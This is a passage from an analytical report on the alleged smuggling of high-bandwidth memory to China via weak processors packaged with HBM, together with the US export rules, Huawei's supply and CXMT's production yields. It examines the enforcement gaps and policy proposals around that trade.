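SemiAnalysis published the first account in April 2025. It alleged that CoAsia Electronics, which distributes Samsung's HBM in Greater China, was supplying HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese chip design services company. Faraday allegedly had the HBM2E packaged with a cheap 16-nanometre processor and sent to China, where someone could detach the memory.

Faraday denied breaching export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that it was "impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering".

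By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed the flow had stopped, because revenue had returned to normal. They credited their own exposure of the scheme, first privately in late January and then in public. Revenue is indirect evidence, since a large order for something else could also cause a temporary jump in sales. Patel and colleagues also warned that other smuggling might be continuing.

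Grunewald and Akula date the shipments to late 2024 and early 2025. Shipments made before 31 December 2024 didn't yet have to evade the country-wide ban.

### The HBM3E trade of 2026

In early November 2026, the technology news site The Information described a similar trade in newer memory in *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia were attaching Samsung and SK Hynix HBM to processors too weak to be useful in data centres. Workshops in China then removed the memory, ruining many stacks. A broker in Shenzhen said that one HBM3E stack cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. TechRadar adds that most of the buyers were Huawei's customers.

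The Information also reported that Huawei had told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves (Stan, 2026, *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*). Both Korean companies told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. As with the teardown, these replies could be true even if other companies passed the memory on to Huawei.

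The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with the supply chain for its report. TechRadar points out that the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. The Information said the full extent of the smuggling was unclear.

If the dealers are right about the type of memory, though, it is easier to tell when it reached China than it was with the 910C. Samsung had been mass-producing HBM3E for only a few months when the ban began, and the Chinese stockpile was mostly HBM2E. Samsung HBM3E on sale in Shenzhen in late 2026 therefore probably arrived after the ban.

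The claim about the 960DT is harder to believe in full. If the chip used eight stacks, as the 910C does, its memory would cost $32,000 at the broker's price. A run of 100,000 chips would need 800,000 stacks, worth $3.2 billion, plus replacements for those the workshops broke. The published accounts don't show a trade anywhere near that size. Huawei may have another source in mind, or it may make few 960DTs.

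The workshops cast doubt on Wang's claim that nobody could recover the memory, but they don't show that anyone recovered it from Faraday's packages, which may have been built differently.

### Whether the packages are lawful

Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* questions whether this is smuggling "if it's technically legal". The exporter argues that BIS judges a package by its processor, and these processors are far below the limits. But this applies only if processing is the package's "dominant function", and TechRadar doubts that anyone could say this of a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory.

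The doubt is strongest in the CoAsia case if Patel and colleagues are right to call the chips "non-functional", because a processor that doesn't work can't give a package its dominant function. A chip that works but is useless is harder to judge, since BIS has provided no test.

A test based on value alone could catch products that BIS meant to exclude, because Grunewald and Akula say that HBM accounts for half the production cost of an ordinary AI chip. A better test would be whether anyone would buy the package for its processor. An exporter who knew that the buyer planned to throw the processor away would then have little defence.

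Even if the export were lawful, the later sales probably wouldn't be, because a detached stack is standalone HBM again and transferring it within China requires a licence. The same applies to a stack that a customer buys for Huawei to build into a 960DT. The United States has little power over a workshop in Shenzhen, so it can realistically punish only the designers, distributors and packaging firms outside China.

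### The BIS rule of November 2026

About two weeks after The Information's report, BIS issued a new rule on advanced chips, mainly to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. This licence requirement doesn't cover HBM, but that hardly matters here, because smugglers aren't selling memory to foreign data centres.

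The rule also tightened the checks on contract chipmakers and packaging firms, which could matter more. BIS already presumed that a processor made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer was a controlled AI chip unless the companies involved could show otherwise. One way to show this was to have an approved packaging firm verify that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Lee, writing in South Korea's *Electronic Times* (2026), counts 24 approved firms, six of them Korean, including Samsung.

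The January 2025 rule covered in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* also required packaging firms to state whether the chip contained HBM. A very weak processor would easily have stayed under the transistor limit, regardless of the memory packaged with it, but these statements could help investigators find weak processors with a suspicious amount of HBM.

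The November rule closes this route to designers based in China or several other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and to designers whose ultimate parent is based in one of them. The chipmaker can also no longer clear these designers' chips through its own checks, so approval of the designer is the only remaining way to avoid the presumption.

This would obstruct a Chinese-owned company that designed a weak processor on one of the covered processes, but not a Taiwanese or South Korean company with no parent in the listed countries. The arrangement that SemiAnalysis alleged at Faraday could therefore still pass. The smuggler described by The Information has a background in the Korean chip industry, according to TechRadar, but the published accounts don't give his company's location. None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists closes the gap for packaged HBM,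 and the BIS (2026) announcement doesn't mention memory.

Samsung did halt some shipments to China that month, but not of HBM. Park reports in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, that Samsung and TSMC told Chinese customers they would pause shipments of some processors they make under contract until the United States granted licences. Samsung's customers included Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance.

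### Did Huawei run out?

Patel and colleagues forecast that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. They expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, compared with 1.175 million if it had enough memory for every processor die. They expected a far larger gap in 2026, when CXMT would make only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, while Chinese factories could supply the processors for more than 5 million.

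Reaching even the lower figure of 250,000 would require every package to work. At the 75% packaging yield that CSIS gives, 2 million stacks would make fewer than 190,000 working packages.

The stockpile may, however, have lasted longer than they expected. If a 910B uses four stacks, half as many as a 910C, the Ascends that SemiAnalysis counts for 2024 and 2025 would have needed about 7.9 million stacks, or about 10.5 million if a quarter of packages failed. That would leave between 2.5 million and 5 million of the 13 million stacks SemiAnalysis thinks China obtained. Other Chinese companies bought some of that memory for their own chips, but Huawei could still have entered 2026 with a useful reserve.

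No public count of Huawei's 2026 output appears to exist, so the forecast remains untested. A high total wouldn't necessarily refute it, because Huawei now sells the 950PR, which may not use HBM. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR, Huawei may have accepted a worse chip because it couldn't get enough HBM.

China's and Huawei's requests are more revealing. According to Patel and colleagues, during trade talks in 2025 China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls, but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or for the machines that print circuits on chips. That suggests memory was the tighter constraint. If The Information's sources are right, Huawei asked customers a year later to find their own HBM, which suggests the same.

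Prices also suggest a shortage, though they don't show how much of it the ban caused. An increase from, say, $500 to $4,000 would be eightfold. The actual rise came after the date when SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out, which fits the forecast. But memory has become more expensive everywhere. Grunewald and Akula cite an estimate that DRAM costs rose by 50% in the last quarter of 2025, largely because of demand from AI companies. Isolating the ban's effect would require knowing what the same stack cost outside China.

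The $4,000 figure also comes from one broker and concerns HBM3E, while the stockpile was mostly HBM2E. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported in 2026 that Chinese AI chipmakers were raising chip prices because of HBM costs. This is consistent with a shortage but doesn't show how many Ascends Huawei could make.

### CXMT's output and Huawei's own brand

Grunewald and Akula were more optimistic than SemiAnalysis about Chinese production. In February 2026, they guessed that Chinese companies could make about 7 million units of HBM that year, enough for about 600,000 AI chips. They call the units "dies", but the figures match only if the units are stacks, with eight stacks per chip and 70% of the packages working. On that reading, their estimate is 3.5 times SemiAnalysis's, though they call it highly uncertain.

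Reports from late 2026 make 7 million look much too high. In November, Downing wrote that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. CXMT had started making HBM3E only a few months earlier and in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. HardverFokusz's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the start of trial production in August and the expected start of mass production at the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests mass production could come in 2027.

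In December, EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) still described CXMT's HBM3E output as limited. CXMT had sent engineering samples in October to Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, and T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

HardverFokusz's breakdown helps explain the low yield. About 30% of production survives the first stage, in which CXMT makes the memory dies, and the later stages seem to yield about 70%. Multiplying the two gives 21%. At a yield of 25%, CXMT would have to start almost three times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get the same number of good ones. It would also use up wafers that could have become ordinary DRAM, which is in short supply too. HardverFokusz adds that the memory performs more like HBM3 than HBM3E.

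Patel and colleagues were right that CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E in 2026, but this hasn't yet relieved the shortage. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, sees CXMT's decision to go ahead at low yields as a sign of how short of memory China is.

This makes Huawei's own-brand memory hard to explain. Huawei announced it in September 2025, and Grunewald and Akula thought that either CXMT or Huawei and its partners might make most of it. If no Chinese company makes HBM in volume, Huawei can't be shipping much of its own unless it relies on foreign dies or the memory isn't really HBM.

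### Proposals for better enforcement

Grunewald and Akula want BIS to send "red flag" warnings to chipmakers and packaging firms about orders in which the HBM would be easy to remove. This is a sensible place to start because the packaging firm sees both the expensive memory and the weak processor. A warning would also make it harder for the firm to claim later that it had suspected nothing. It would do little to stop a firm that was already complicit, so Grunewald and Akula also call for investigations and penalties.

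They also support rewards for whistleblowers. In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create such a programme and fund the rewards from penalties. Rewards suit this trade well because an employee of the design company would know that nobody wanted the processor, whereas a customs officer who opened one of the packages would only find a real processor, as declared.

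BIS would still need staff to follow up the tips. Grunewald and Akula urged Congress to grant the president's request of $303 million for the bureau, a 60% increase. That implies a budget of about $190 million at the time, less than a fifth of their estimate of Samsung's memory sales to China in the last month before the ban.

Patel and colleagues put more emphasis on cooperation with South Korea. Samsung knows which distributors and designers order its HBM and could ask why a company with no serious AI processor wants so much of it. South Korean officials are better placed than American ones to make Samsung ask such questions.

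More money and better information won't help much if Washington gives up export controls in trade negotiations. In November 2025, BIS put a one-year suspension on a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to listed companies' majority-owned subsidiaries. Grunewald and Akula say the suspension was part of wider talks with China, and that similar concerns seem to have stopped BIS from adding CXMT to the list.

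### Whether the ban speeds up Chinese memory making

Some critics think stricter enforcement would be self-defeating. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that US controls on AI chips had failed and had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, and he was talking about processors, but the argument applies at least as well to memory. The ban gave CXMT customers who can't lawfully buy from Samsung. T-Head and Cambricon would have less reason to test CXMT's HBM3E if they could order Samsung's.

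Patel and colleagues reply that China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the controls and would continue without them. In their view, sales to China only supply its companies until their own factories are ready. The timing partly supports them, since Huawei and CXMT were already developing HBM2 in August 2024, before the ban. The AI boom would also have given CXMT a reason to enter the market. The ban didn't start that work, though it probably made it more urgent and more profitable.

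Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to hold CXMT back in the meantime, but they have had limited effect so far because CXMT bought years' worth of machines in advance. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that CXMT has enough machines to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027, and they expect it to have trouble expanding after that. If they are right, CXMT's progress so far is a poor guide to how fast it can grow once it needs new machines.
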